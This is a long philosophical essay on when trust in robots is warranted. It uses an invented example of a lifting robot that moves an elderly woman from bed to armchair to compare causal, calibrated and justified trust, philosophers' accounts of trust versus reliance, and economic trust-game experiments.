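# When Trust in Robots Is Warranted

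## What it means for trust in a robot to be warranted

People trust a robot when they let it act on them or near them without being able to check beforehand everything it will do. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have already worked in private homes, and that companies including Tesla, Figure and 1X are developing robots for the places where people live and work. A good deal of research has examined how much people trust such machines. Whether that trust is warranted, meaning whether people are right to trust the machines, is a separate question.

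The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the terms. A woman in her seventies lives at home and cannot stand up without help. Every morning a robot on a wheeled base slides two padded arms beneath her, lifts her off the bed, turns, and sets her down in an armchair.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trusting something means accepting vulnerability to its actions while believing that it will do what you trust it to do. For example, a woman trusts a robot if she lets it take her weight, knowing that it could drop her and believing that it won't.

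Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no moral expectation of it. People rely on alarm clocks, and a broken clock disappoints them without betraying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits this contrast to the philosopher Annette Baier and reports that most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment from the trusted person, though they have not agreed on what the factor is. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, apply the contrast to machines, arguing that it makes sense to rely on a car but not to demand an apology from it.

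Robots fit this division badly, because people readily treat them as if they had intentions. For that reason, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use "trust" for artificial intelligence and "reliance" for automation to which the user attributes no intent. Users' tendency to attribute intentions to robots explains why the woman might feel let down by a robot that drops her but not by a stool that collapses. It doesn't settle whether the robot owed her anything.

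Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party that makes it deserve trust for a stated task and setting. A doctor may deserve trust about a prescription but not about a car's brakes. Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years with no medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know she was unqualified. People also withhold trust from those who deserve it, often out of prejudice.

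Trust also requires vulnerability and uncertainty. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the person herself must believe that some event would be bad for her and that it is possible but not certain. If the robot could not possibly drop the woman, she would have no need to trust it. She can rely on a safe lift and still feel vulnerable because, as the philosopher Richard Holton argues, relying on an event only requires planning on it, not believing that it will happen.

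Trust involves accepting a risk, so a user who thinks the robot cannot fail does not, strictly, trust it, even if she willingly lets it lift her. Similarly, a study that asks volunteers whether they trust a system does not measure trust if the system's errors can't harm them. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven language datasets used to study whether people can interpret a model's decisions. Only two or three of the tasks took enough effort that people would depend on the model and also involved errors that would hurt anyone. The cut-offs were rough, since the researchers used text length as a measure of effort. A robot can be trustworthy without anyone being at risk, and an engineer can learn a lot about it by having it lift a weighted dummy a thousand times, without having to trust it.

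### The contract

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust in artificial intelligence is always trust that a system will do something in particular. A person trusts the system to keep a *contract*, an explicit or implicit statement of what she trusts it to do, for whom and under which conditions. A robot keeps the contract if it behaves as the statement describes, but the robot makes no promise, and the obligation to see that the contract is kept falls on the developer.

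Their example is a classifier that gets a two-way choice right half the time, no better than a coin toss. If its errors cluster in one recognisable group of cases, a user who knows the pattern can trust it on the other cases despite its low overall accuracy. A usable contract for that system is "it is accurate for applicants of this kind" rather than simply "it is accurate".

For robots that touch people, Pagliarani and colleagues want every safety claim to state the intended users, the task, the environment, the permitted kinds of contact, and any assumptions about training or protective equipment. A contract for the bed-to-chair robot might run like this:

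| Term | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| User | One adult, for whom the installer set the robot up. She can follow spoken instructions and cannot bear weight on her legs. |
| Task | Lifting her from the bed to the armchair and back. No lifting from the floor, no bathing, no stairs. |
| Room | Her bedroom, with the bed and armchair where the installer measured them and a dry, clear floor. |
| Weight limit | 120 kg, counting clothes, blankets and anything she is holding. |
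| Permitted contact | Padded arms behind her back and under her thighs. No contact with her head or neck, and none with anybody else. |
| Stop command | When anyone in the room says "stop" or presses the red button, the arms halt within half a second and go on holding her. They lower her onto the nearer seat when she or her carer asks. |

The stop command is more complicated than a power saw's, which only has to cut the power. A robot that went limp while holding a person in the air would endanger them.

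The contract names one woman as the user, but other people come within reach of the robot's arms, including her carer every morning, the grandson who runs in to say hello, and the plumber looking for the radiator valve. The woman agreed to the robot and the carer accepted it as part of the job, but the visitors never agreed to it. They may not know that it can move, in which case they neither trust nor distrust it. Measuring how much the woman trusts the robot doesn't show whether they are safe.

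For Pagliarani and colleagues, a robot's trustworthiness depends on how well it supports appropriate reliance by bystanders as well as direct users. In their example, a humanoid hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. The designer lists patients, visitors and staff separately, sets contact limits for each group, and has the robot apply the cautious limits whenever it cannot tell who someone is. The bedroom contract instead forbids all contact with visitors, which is easy to write but hard to keep in a small bedroom with a child in it.

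### Warranted trust and the causal test

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system to keep a contract *warranted* if the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust. They use "causes" in the experimental sense, meaning that changing the ability would change the trust. If it would not, the trust is unwarranted, even if the system is excellent.

Their example is a user who trusts a program's predictions because the program has a polished interface. Good interfaces and good predictions tend to go together, but only because a developer with a large budget can pay for both. If the predictions got worse and the interface stayed the same, this user would trust the program as much as before, whereas a user who trusted it for its performance would trust it less. A robot's cream-coloured padding and soft voice could win trust in the same way as the interface.

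The definition suggests a test in three steps:

1. Measure how much the person trusts the system.
2. Change the system's real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with one that never errs.
3. Measure the person's trust again.

The amount by which trust moves indicates how far it was warranted.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that researchers typically run the test by altering the system and then measuring how much people rely on it, for instance by counting how often they follow its advice. Each step is harder with a robot that lifts people. Experimenters may not weaken the arms of a robot that is holding a person, so they need a harness, a simulation or a dummy. Reliance may not reflect trust, because a woman who has no carer on Sundays will use the robot then whatever she thinks of it. Whether she passes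 also depends on how long the experimenter waits before measuring again. If a motor weakens overnight and no lift has yet gone wrong, her trust will be the same the next day, but after a month of shaky lifts it would have fallen.

A deeper problem is that the definition does not limit the size of the change. It requires only that changing the robot's ability could, in theory, change the user's trust. If the robot became unable to raise its arms, even a user who had trusted it for its padding would notice, so the definition would count her original trust as warranted. The test is useful only if the change stays within a range that matters, say from one slip in a million lifts to one in a thousand. Hardly any user could detect that difference from her own experience. At two lifts a day and one slip in a thousand, she has nearly an even chance of going a whole year without a slip. For her trust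 to respond to a difference of that size, she needs information from beyond her own experience.

Distrust is also warranted when a system's inability to keep the contract causes it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research? (2022)* makes avoiding unwarranted distrust a goal alongside avoiding unwarranted trust. A user who refuses the robot after it has twice brushed her neck is acting on good information, but one who refuses it because of a film she saw may spend the day in bed unnecessarily.

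### Calibrated and justified trust

Writers on trust often use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably. Jacovi and colleagues mention this usage without objecting to it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found "calibrated trust" in 16, "appropriate reliance" in 8 and "warranted trust" in 6, often with more than one definition per term.

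Warranted trust is different from calibrated trust. Trust is *calibrated* when its level matches how trustworthy the system is, whatever caused it. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for tracking trust while people use an AI system, subtracts the estimate of the machine's trustworthiness from the estimate of the person's trust, without considering what caused that trust. If the difference stays within a chosen threshold, the trust counts as well calibrated. A larger positive difference is *overtrust*, trust beyond what the system's trustworthiness supports, and a larger negative one is undertrust.

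Let *w* be the probability that the robot keeps its contract on a given lift, and let *T*(*w*) be the probability that the woman would assign to this if *w* were the true figure. Her trust is calibrated if *T*(*w*) is close to *w* at the robot's actual value of *w*. It is warranted if *T* changes as *w* changes, so that the curve of *T* against *w* has a slope. The engineering literature calls something like this slope *resolution*. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes low resolution as large changes in a system's capability producing only small changes in trust. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at 60% or 90% of its grasps.

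"Justified" has the least settled meaning of the three words. Jacovi and colleagues report that sociologists call trust justified if nobody betrayed it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls trust in a robot justified when the robot's actual capabilities meet people's expectations and it communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word for trust that is rational, for instance because the person has good evidence. Only this last sense is worth keeping, because neither calibration nor warrant covers it.

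Three imaginary users show each property alone. The robot's failure rates are dreadful, to keep the arithmetic easy.

- The robot keeps its contract in 99 lifts out of 100, and Anna puts the figure at exactly 99, because the padding is such a soothing colour. Her trust is calibrated by luck. If the bearings wore down until the true figure was 90, she would still say 99.
- Berta cannot stand whining noises. As the bearings wear, the motor whines more, and her estimate slides from 99 to 97 while the true figure slides from 95 to 80. The robot's condition drives her trust, so the trust is warranted. It is also far too high throughout, and the only thing she could tell anyone is that the noise gets on her nerves.
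- Clara, before her first lift, reads a certificate from a reputable inspector and checks his name against the register. A dishonest dealer forged it, and the robot fails one lift in five. Her trust is justified, as the trust of Alemi's patients may well have been. It is badly calibrated, and no repair or further damage to the robot would have altered a word on the paper.

Anna's kind of trust would do no harm if robots never changed, but they do. Pagliarani and colleagues single out the user whose confidence grows through uneventful use while the robot's hardware wears. Mehrotra and colleagues are less strict and hold that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Their example is a shopping website whose attractive design leads a visitor to trust its content. The example is strange, because that trust is appropriate only if the goods happen to be as good as the design.

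Benk and Sokol raise a different objection to calibration, which is that it assumes a known, fixed standard of correctness. In their example, a hiker in a storm follows an app's advice to take the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no trees, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust was well calibrated about distance, but distance wasn't all that mattered. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to using it where people haven't yet settled what they want or what options they have. The bedroom example includes both kinds of problem. Whether the robot dropped the woman has a definite answer, but there may be no answer to whether she should be up at all today, with a sore hip and nobody in the house until six. The contract has a definite standard because it is narrow and leaves such questions out.

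### Causes and reasons

Berta's case shows a weakness in the causal definition. The state of the bearings causes her trust to fall, but she could give no reason for trusting less. The three-step test belongs to the psychological study of trust, which describes what produces the attitude and what would change it. A normative account is about whether a person should trust, given what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy phrases this question as "Ought I to trust or not?", and an answer has to cite evidence. Jacovi and colleagues' definition is psychological, but they use it normatively when they conclude that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted.

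They defend the choice by arguing that judging trust by whether it ended in betrayal works poorly even between people, since a capable and well-meaning friend may catch a cold and fail to turn up. Machines have no intentions to weigh and their capabilities are well defined, so they can be held to a stricter, causal standard. But the capabilities of a robot in a cluttered bedroom are less well defined than this suggests. The argument also explains why a causal standard is possible for machines without showing that it is sufficient.

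A defender could add that Berta's spine is protected because her trust falls when the robot gets worse, whether or not she can say why. That is a fair reply as long as she decides only for herself. But her daughter, deciding whether to go away for the weekend, cannot tell the condition of the bearings from her mother's mood. Neither can the agency that sends a carer into the room, or whoever is responsible for the grandson. They need evidence that they can state and that would have been different had the robot been worse. Berta's irritation does not meet the first requirement, and Clara's certificate does not meet the second.

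Evidence that trust is warranted is hard to get from many robots because of *epistemic opacity*, which means that people cannot survey or follow a system's steps from input to output. *Transparency* is access to the inner workings that produce a system's behaviour. Whether warranted trust requires transparency or can rest on behaviour alone is disputed. *Explainability* is the ability of a system, or of a tool applied to it, to give reasons for its decisions.

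A robot's *predictability* is the degree to which its behaviour matches what someone who knows its goal expects. Its *legibility* is the degree to which its motion reveals its goal to an observer. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that exaggerated motion may increase legibility while reducing predictability. For example, if the bed-to-chair robot swings its arms wide to the left, a newcomer sees early on that it is heading for the armchair, but the woman, who already knew that and expected a shorter path, is frightened.

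## Grounds of trust between people, and whether robots can meet them

In the invented example, a carer called Ruth still comes every morning to help the woman wash and dress. Before the robot arrived, Ruth also lifted her, and the woman trusted her to do it. Whether the woman can trust the robot in the same way, or can only rely on it, depends on what her trust in Ruth involved besides expecting a safe lift. Philosophers disagree about what this extra factor is.

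### Goodwill and being counted on

Baier's contrast between trust and reliance also holds among people. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a teacher who leaves for class when he sees a colleague take her daily walk past his door. He would have no complaint if she stayed home one day, but he would feel betrayed if she had promised to knock and forgot. Baier explained that a person who trusts someone counts on their goodwill and feels betrayed on finding that there was none. In her view, people can rely on objects but not trust them.

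Onora O'Neill challenged the goodwill requirement by pointing out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. According to Nguyen, most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Karen Jones first described trust as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence. In her later, more specific account, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. Ruth fits this description. When the roads are icy, she sets off early because she knows the woman is lying in bed waiting.

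Jones argues that this trait matters by imagining a world without it. Everyone there is rational, follows all the other moral rules and can read everyone else perfectly, but nobody ever acts because somebody is counting on them. Jones thinks people in that world would be safe and could predict each other, but could not enlist each other in their plans.

To meet Jones's condition, a robot would have to recognize that the woman was counting on it and treat this as a reason to hold her. The bedroom robot already senses things such as the load on each arm, and its engineers could add a sensor that detects when she lets her muscles go slack, and have the arms tighten their hold. But the arms would tighten just the same around a weighted dummy, because they respond to slackness, which is only a sign that somebody may be counting on them. Durán and Pozzi discuss a proposal by Chen that sets a weaker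 condition, "trust-responsiveness", which is a disposition to prove reliable when others place their trust in the machine. A robot could have that disposition, but the trust itself would make no difference to what it did, since a decent lifting robot holds a user who loathes it as firmly as one who is fond of it.

On Jones's account, then, Ruth is trustworthy and the robot isn't a candidate for trustworthiness. The difference hardly matters in an ordinary lift, but it matters when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. If the woman slips to the floor, Ruth sees that she needs help and finds a way to give it, even if nobody told her to. The robot's contract excludes lifting from the floor, and the robot has no concern for the woman that could make up for that gap. The woman can trust Ruth in situations that neither of them has thought of, but her confidence in the robot should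 be limited to the situations its makers designed and tested it for.

### Betrayal, interest and commitment

Richard Holton thinks the extra factor is the attitude of the person who trusts. On his account, trusting someone means relying on her from the "participant stance", in which people praise and blame each other and are ready to feel betrayed. His central case is the trust fall, in which a person falls backwards into other people's arms. She decides to trust them without knowing that they will catch her. Holton concludes that trust can be voluntary and go beyond the evidence. Nguyen thinks the trust fall is a poor model, because people do it when they don't yet trust each other and want to learn to. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi similarly describes the faller as acting as if she trusted.

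The woman's first lift by the robot is much like a trust fall, since she lets her weight go onto arms that have never held her. One reason to trust a person beyond the evidence is that the trust may inspire her to live up to it. A nervous trainee carer may well lift better because the woman shows some faith in her. This reason doesn't apply to a robot, because trusting it doesn't make its worn parts work any better. Trusting beyond the evidence adds the same risk in both cases, but with the robot the most the woman can gain is to feel calmer that morning.

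Holton's account does not rule out taking the participant stance towards a machine. Hannibal (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, cites studies of how people assign responsibility and blame to robots when something goes wrong. That people blame robots does not show that the blame is fitting. Durán and Pozzi point out that accounts of trust built on moral expectation require a trusted party who knows that someone is trusting her and can deserve blame for letting them down. Robots meet neither condition.

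Russell Hardin, a political theorist, bases trust on the trusted person's own interest in continuing the relationship. A householder trusts the window cleaner because the cleaner wants next month's work and so has reason to take the householder's interests into account. Trust of this kind doesn't require affection, so the account suits dealings between near-strangers. It also implies that trust should end when that interest does, for instance when the window cleaner is about to retire. The account seems less convincing for friends. We expect a friend to keep a secret because she cares about us, and would think less of her if she kept it only to avoid trouble.

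The robot has no interest in its relationship with the woman, since it neither gains nor loses anything if she sends it back. The company that made it does have an interest, as long as it wants her to renew her service plan or fears bad press from an accident. On Hardin's account, the woman's daughter should therefore ask what the company would lose if the robot dropped her mother, and whether that would still be true after the company stopped selling the model.

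A thinner theory, which Durán and Pozzi call the rational choice account, leaves out motives. On this account, trusting means only estimating how likely the other party is to do what the truster wants. Robots easily meet this standard, which critics see as a flaw in the theory. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes object that such an estimate cannot explain why people feel betrayed by malice and angry at negligence. In their view, the theory describes reliance rather than trust.

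On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has committed herself to doing it and to rely on her to do it. Hawley's argument starts from distrust. A person either relies on something or doesn't, but people can trust someone, distrust her, or do neither. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts his doctor to repair his car. Distrust includes criticism, and it would be unfair to criticise the doctor for not repairing the car, because she never committed herself to doing so.

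On Hawley's account, the woman neither trusts nor distrusts the robot, however well or badly the lifts go, because it made none of the commitments in the bedroom contract. She can trust the company, because Hawley allows trust in groups and organisations. Hawley's account has its own difficulty with betrayal, though. Nguyen says that if the people who build laptops for Apple broke their commitment to make them work, he might be furious but would not feel betrayed, because he thinks betrayal needs more closeness than that.

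### Trust that is already there

All these accounts begin with two separate parties and ask what one has to think of the other before she trusts. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who writes about robots, objects to this starting point, which he calls contractarian-individualist because it pictures individuals who first exist on their own and then create a relationship by deciding to trust. He prefers a phenomenological-social approach, in which people are in relationships from the start and trust comes with them. A small child, for example, trusts her parents without first assessing them.

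Coeckelbergh argues that people sometimes cannot help trusting, even with good reasons not to, or cannot help mistrusting. A defender of the individualist picture might concede that people trust by default and only start assessing when something seems wrong. Coeckelbergh replies that calling trust a default still assumes that people could choose to change it.

He argues that trust between people requires a language in which to make promises and state expectations, freedom on both sides, and a social relation. Robots do not have language or freedom in the full sense, but they can appear to, and a person may then treat one as a "quasi-other" and give it what he calls virtual trust. He also thinks trust can grow without this appearance, because a person lives with a machine and gets used to it. He concludes that people already trust robots, although cultures differ in which uses they find acceptable.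 He suggests that some societies would find robots in elderly care less troubling than others would.

This is probably the most accurate description of how the woman came to trust anybody in her bedroom. She didn't vet Ruth. An agency sent Ruth, who let herself in with the key from the key safe, and within a fortnight they were comfortable enough to argue about the radio. The same agency might have supplied the robot. But how trust arises does not settle whether it is warranted, and trust that comes with an arrangement is only as good as the checks behind it. If the agency checks its carers' references but never inspects its robots, the woman's confidence is warranted at most in Ruth's case.

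A robot can appear to meet Coeckelbergh's first condition without being any more reliable. One that runs a language model can now promise, in fluent English, never to drop her, but the promise doesn't make its arms any stronger.

### The case for reliance only

Durán and Pozzi set out a dilemma that sceptics draw from these results. If trust requires goodwill or moral obligation, then trusting a machine means crediting it with human traits it lacks. If trust requires neither, it is no different from reliance. The philosopher Mark Ryan concludes that people should say "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Hatherley, writing about medicine, calls the pursuit of trustworthy AI a conceptual misunderstanding, because a machine cannot be subject to moral demands.

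Other sceptics object to the consequences. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming harm on a system's autonomy or consciousness. She thinks AI should help make people and institutions more trustworthy but isn't itself something to trust. The philosopher Jonathan Tallant regards the promotion of trust in self-driving cars as marketing. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that patients who learn to equate trust with accuracy might think less of human doctors, since an AI system may sometimes be more accurate.

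Massaguer Gómez (2025), in *Should we Trust Social Robots?*, combines the conceptual objection with the practical one. People can come to trust social robots in something like the way they trust other people, because they perceive and treat the robots as trustworthy. But the robots seem to lack the properties that would make them capable of being either trustworthy or untrustworthy. Massaguer Gómez calls this a paradoxical state of trust without trustworthiness, and concludes that people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because such trust can do harm and attempts to put the harm right may run into responsibility gaps, where nobody can fairly be held to answer for it.

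Masotti's *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* suggests an explanation for the paradox. In humans, displaying certain emotions is a reliable sign of trustworthiness, so people have learned to judge each other by it. When a machine displays the same emotions, people judge it the same way, even though its displays have no such connection to trustworthiness.

The argument depends on a particular meaning of "trustworthy". If the word means having the moral capacities of a trusted friend, the lifting robot is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number is neither heavy nor light. If it means deserving trust for a stated task, the robot can be either, and its owner should find out which. Massaguer Gómez denies robots only the first kind of trustworthiness. So a woman who refuses the robot after it has twice brushed her neck can judge it untrustworthy for lifting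 her without accusing it of bad character.

The claim that people should not trust social robots is also of little practical help to someone who cannot stand up, because it concerns her attitude and leaves open whether she should let the robot lift her. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, find a flat "should not" too reductive and ask how far trust in such robots is suitable. Safdari, in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, argues that reliability alone does not capture the character of people's dealings with machines. Safdari may be right, but a sceptic can agree, because Massaguer Gómez's objection is that robots don't merit dealings of that character.

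### Four replies and a broken wrist

Several philosophers argue that we can trust something that has no motives or obligations. We can compare their proposals by asking who, if anyone, betrays the woman in another invented example. One night the manufacturer sends the robot a software update that changes how it estimates weight. The next morning, while Ruth is in the kitchen, the robot's left arm dips halfway through the lift, and the woman slides to the carpet and breaks her wrist.

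Granting the robot a small amount of agency is not enough to show that it has wronged the woman. Starke and colleagues grant such agency to AI systems by comparing them to the Berlin key, which its user can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The philosopher Bruno Latour had described the key as playing a part in getting people to lock up, and Starke and colleagues take it to be an agent in a minimal sense. If a key can be an agent, so can a medical AI system, and so presumably can a robot. But agency this thin brings no obligations, which is why a Berlin key that jams has not wronged the tenant.

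#### Not questioning

Nguyen gives a more interesting account of how an object can betray us. He accepts that trusting agents is one form of trust but argues that there is another, which he calls the unquestioning attitude. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. A person who trusts her climbing rope is disposed both to accept immediately that it will hold and to set aside questions about whether to accept this. She can still lose the attitude, but that takes a stronger reason than would normally count against believing that the rope will hold.

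Nguyen's evidence comes from how people talk and from what changes when trust breaks down. Survivors describe an earthquake as a betrayal by the ground. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and judged their goodwill the same, but he could no longer drive without worrying about them. Beginning climbers often have every reason to think the rope will hold and still can't put it out of their minds. One trainer has them jump off just above their last anchor point repeatedly until falling bores them.

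He explains the sense of being betrayed by an object by noting that people build some things into their own functioning. A collapsed bookshelf annoys its owner, but people react more sharply when a car's steering or their own memory fails, because something they were using as part of themselves has stopped working that way. He counts wheelchairs and walking sticks among the objects that provoke the strongest sense of betrayal.

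The lifting robot belongs on that list. It stands in for the woman's legs, and after a few hundred lifts she stops thinking about it while it lifts her. When the arm dips, she may feel betrayed by the robot, as she did by her knees when they first gave way. This feeling makes sense even though the robot is not morally at fault, and it has no bearing on who should pay for the injured wrist.

Nguyen acknowledges that his kind of trust is dangerous, since it works by removing checks. He describes a technological form of gullibility, in which people make new devices part of their lives too readily, and he notes that others can change how a complex device works without the user knowing. The update changed the woman's robot in this way, so the robot holding her on the morning of the accident worked slightly differently from the one she had gained confidence in over several months.

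Warranted trust has to change when the robot's trustworthiness changes, but a disposition to turn questions aside makes trust less sensitive to gradual decline, which is how robots often get worse. Nguyen argues that someone who accepts a conclusion on trust is deferring to deliberation that took place elsewhere, not skipping it. This suggests that the woman could reasonably stop questioning the robot if somebody else kept checking it, such as an engineer who tested the arms with a weight every month and after each update, but that without such checks her peace of mind would have no basis.

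#### Not monitoring

Ferrario and colleagues remove the moral element as well. As Durán and Pozzi report their view, a person has *simple trust* in a system when she relies on it without continually updating her beliefs about how reliable it is. For example, a doctor using a program that recommends treatments checks its advice at first. After enough good results, she stops checking and trusts it. If she also believes the program is trustworthy, she has paradigmatic trust. On this view, trust comes in degrees and requires no feelings or duties on the machine's side.

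Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should need monitoring. People rely on shelves and staircases for years without checking them, and it seems odd to say that this turns their reliance into trust. This is a good objection, and it makes the absence of monitoring a poor candidate for what distinguishes trust from mere reliance.

Still, Ferrario's account focuses on whether Ruth can put the kettle on while the robot is lifting, which she has to decide every day. The account has no place for betrayal, so it locates the failure in Ruth's monitoring. She had stopped monitoring on the basis of the old software and did not start again when the software changed, possibly because no one told her. Monitoring by the woman being lifted is worth less than Ruth's, because by the time she feels the arm dip she can only say "stop" and hope that the command still works.

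#### Handing over discretion

Philip Nickel restores the moral element of trust and places it outside the machine. On his account, to trust something is to give it discretionary authority, meaning authority to settle matters within limits, while expecting both that it will function well and that it ought to. For example, a doctor who lets a program estimate which surgical patients will need intensive care has handed over part of a judgement that was hers to make. The program's proper function sets the standard it ought to meet. The people who designed and developed the program, not the program itself, have a moral obligation to see that it meets that standard.

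For the lifting robot this means finding out what discretion it has. A machine that raises its arms when someone presses a button has almost none. The lifting robot might judge whether the woman is lying in a safe position, how fast to lift her, and whether to refuse. Ruth used to make these judgements, with the woman having a say, so both have handed over some discretion. On the morning of the accident the robot misjudged the woman's weight, which they had left to it. The developers failed in their obligation if they released the update without adequate testing. Ruth may share the blame if she handed the robot a judgement that was never hers to give away, such as whether the woman's new dizziness made lifting unsafe.

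Durán and Pozzi find it unclear whom or what a person ultimately trusts on Nickel's account, because trust in the machine seems to become trust in the people who made it. That is a fair criticism of the account as a theory of whom the woman trusts. But it divides up duties more precisely than its rivals, because it bases them on what someone actually handed over. It doesn't explain duties to people who handed over nothing. The grandson who runs in to say hello gave the robot no authority, yet the developers owe him protection too. They would owe it even if he had never heard of the robot, so the duty can't come from his trust.

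#### Trusting the makers

Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Sanford Goldberg similarly suggests that when people are angry at a phone that fails, their sense of betrayal is really aimed at the company.

This fits the accident very well if the manufacturer had known about the fault for three weeks and sent the update anyway. In that case, people betrayed the woman in the ordinary sense that Baier had in mind, though none of them was in the room. If the developers tested the update properly and nobody could have expected the fault, they let her down without betraying her. Durán and Pozzi raise this possibility as a problem for Sutrop, since designers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do.

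Trust in a robot's makers gives less support for trusting the robot once it is worn out. Nguyen gives the example of a climber with an old rope. She knows that the manufacturer meant well and made a good rope, but she has to decide whether this one will still hold after all the use it has had. Someone relying on a lifting robot in its sixth year, with its second owner and its manufacturer out of business, has to make the same kind of decision. Trust in the makers is a reason to think the robot was well designed, but only a weak reason to think its left arm will work this morning. If the arm fails because the agency skipped the annual service it had promised, the agency has betrayed the user's trust, however honest the engineers were.

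### Which disagreements matter

Much of the dispute over whether the woman "trusts" or "relies on" the robot is about words, because settling it would change only what people call her attitude. Ryan and Nguyen could agree that the robot has no motives, agree about its record, and agree that she may let it lift her. Ryan would still say that she finds it reliable, and Nguyen that she trusts it, though Nguyen adds that he cares more about the attitude than the label. Whichever word they choose, she has accepted that the robot could hurt her, believing that it will not.

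The label matters more in an advertisement. A company that sells its robot as a trusted member of the family invites customers to judge it as they would a person, which is the habit Masotti warns about. Here the sceptics' preference for plainer words is also good practical advice.

Other disagreements affect what the woman ought to do, as the morning after the accident shows. Ruth arrives early and says that she is sorry, that she hardly slept, and that she should have stayed in the room. The robot says in its soft voice that it is sorry too. Ruth's apology is evidence of how much she minds, and someone who minds that much will probably stay by the bed from now on. The woman therefore has reason to go on trusting her, perhaps a little more than the record alone would support. The robot would say the same thing whether or not anyone had corrected the fault, so the woman should ignore its apology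 and find out whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the update.

If she sees the robot as a party to the relationship, she may forgive it instead of reporting the fault. Nickel, Sutrop and Bryson would all have her complain to the company, and they are right, whatever she calls her attitude to the robot. She may also have a complaint against the agency. She can feel betrayed by the robot, as Nguyen allows, and still make either complaint.

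Coeckelbergh thinks that a robot's appearance is a proper means of bringing people's expectations into line with what it can do, while Massaguer Gómez's argument gives designers a reason to avoid anything that makes a robot seem like someone who could keep faith. The two positions are partly compatible, because a voice can convey information without suggesting a character. For example, a robot can say "Lifting now, left side first" to let the woman know what is about to happen. "I've got you, love" was true when Ruth said it, but from a robot it would suggest someone who could keep faith.

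## How uncertainty and physical risk change what trust requires

The woman is helpless for the few seconds it takes the robot to move her from the bed to the armchair. She cannot catch herself if she slips, and if she shouts "stop" she is left hanging. She was just as helpless when Ruth lifted her, but the robot changes what could go wrong and how much of it she can anticipate.

Hannibal and her co-author Astrid Weiss use *Rest Energy*, a 1980 performance, to explain how such moments relate to trust. The artists Marina Abramović and Ulay held a drawn bow between them for about four minutes, with the arrow pointing at Abramović's heart. Hannibal and Weiss treat risk, uncertainty and vulnerability as preconditions of trust. The performance involved all three, because the arrow could have hurt her, neither artist could be sure it wouldn't, and she had put herself in its path.

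Some critics complain that engineers see vulnerability only as something to remove, because removing it would also remove the need for trust. Someone in mid-air would lose nothing by that, since she needs trust only for the danger that remains after the engineers have done what they can.

### Motives and machinery

Ruth might drop the woman because she is careless or in a temper, or because her back gives way. A robot's bearings can fail, but it cannot be in a temper. So the woman has to wonder both what Ruth will try to do and whether she can do it, whereas with the robot only the second worry remains. (Malice can still get in from outside, if somebody hacks it.)

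Experiments with money suggest that people care whether chance or another person decides the outcome of a gamble, though the results conflict on which they prefer. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered players a choice between a certain 10 dollars and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. For some players, a draw from an urn decided the gamble. For others, a second player decided, and she earned 22 dollars if she left the first player with 8 but only 15 if she gave him 15. Each first player named the lowest chance of getting 15 dollars at which he would gamble. Someone who cared only about his average winnings would accept any chance above about 0.29. On average, players asked for 0.37 when the urn decided, 0.32 when the draw also set another person's payment, and 0.54 when a person decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap to people's dislike of being betrayed,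 beyond their dislike of losing money.

On that evidence, people should accept worse odds from a machine than from a stranger. But Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *How to explain risky choices in trust games*, found that people were more willing to gamble on a person. Told they had a 46% chance of turning 5 dollars into 10, more participants took the risk when the 5 dollars went to another player than when it went into a lottery. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, attribute such results to people's reluctance to insult a partner by withholding trust. The studies may conflict because Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the lowest odds they would accept, while Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked them whether they would take a gamble at stated odds.

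The woman can't insult a robot by refusing it, so she can drop that reason for saying yes. Fetchenhauer and Dunning found that the stated odds affected people's choices about the lottery more than their choices about the other player. If she treats the robot more like the lottery, her trust will follow its real performance more closely, as warranted trust should. However, these players were risking a few dollars, not physical injury.

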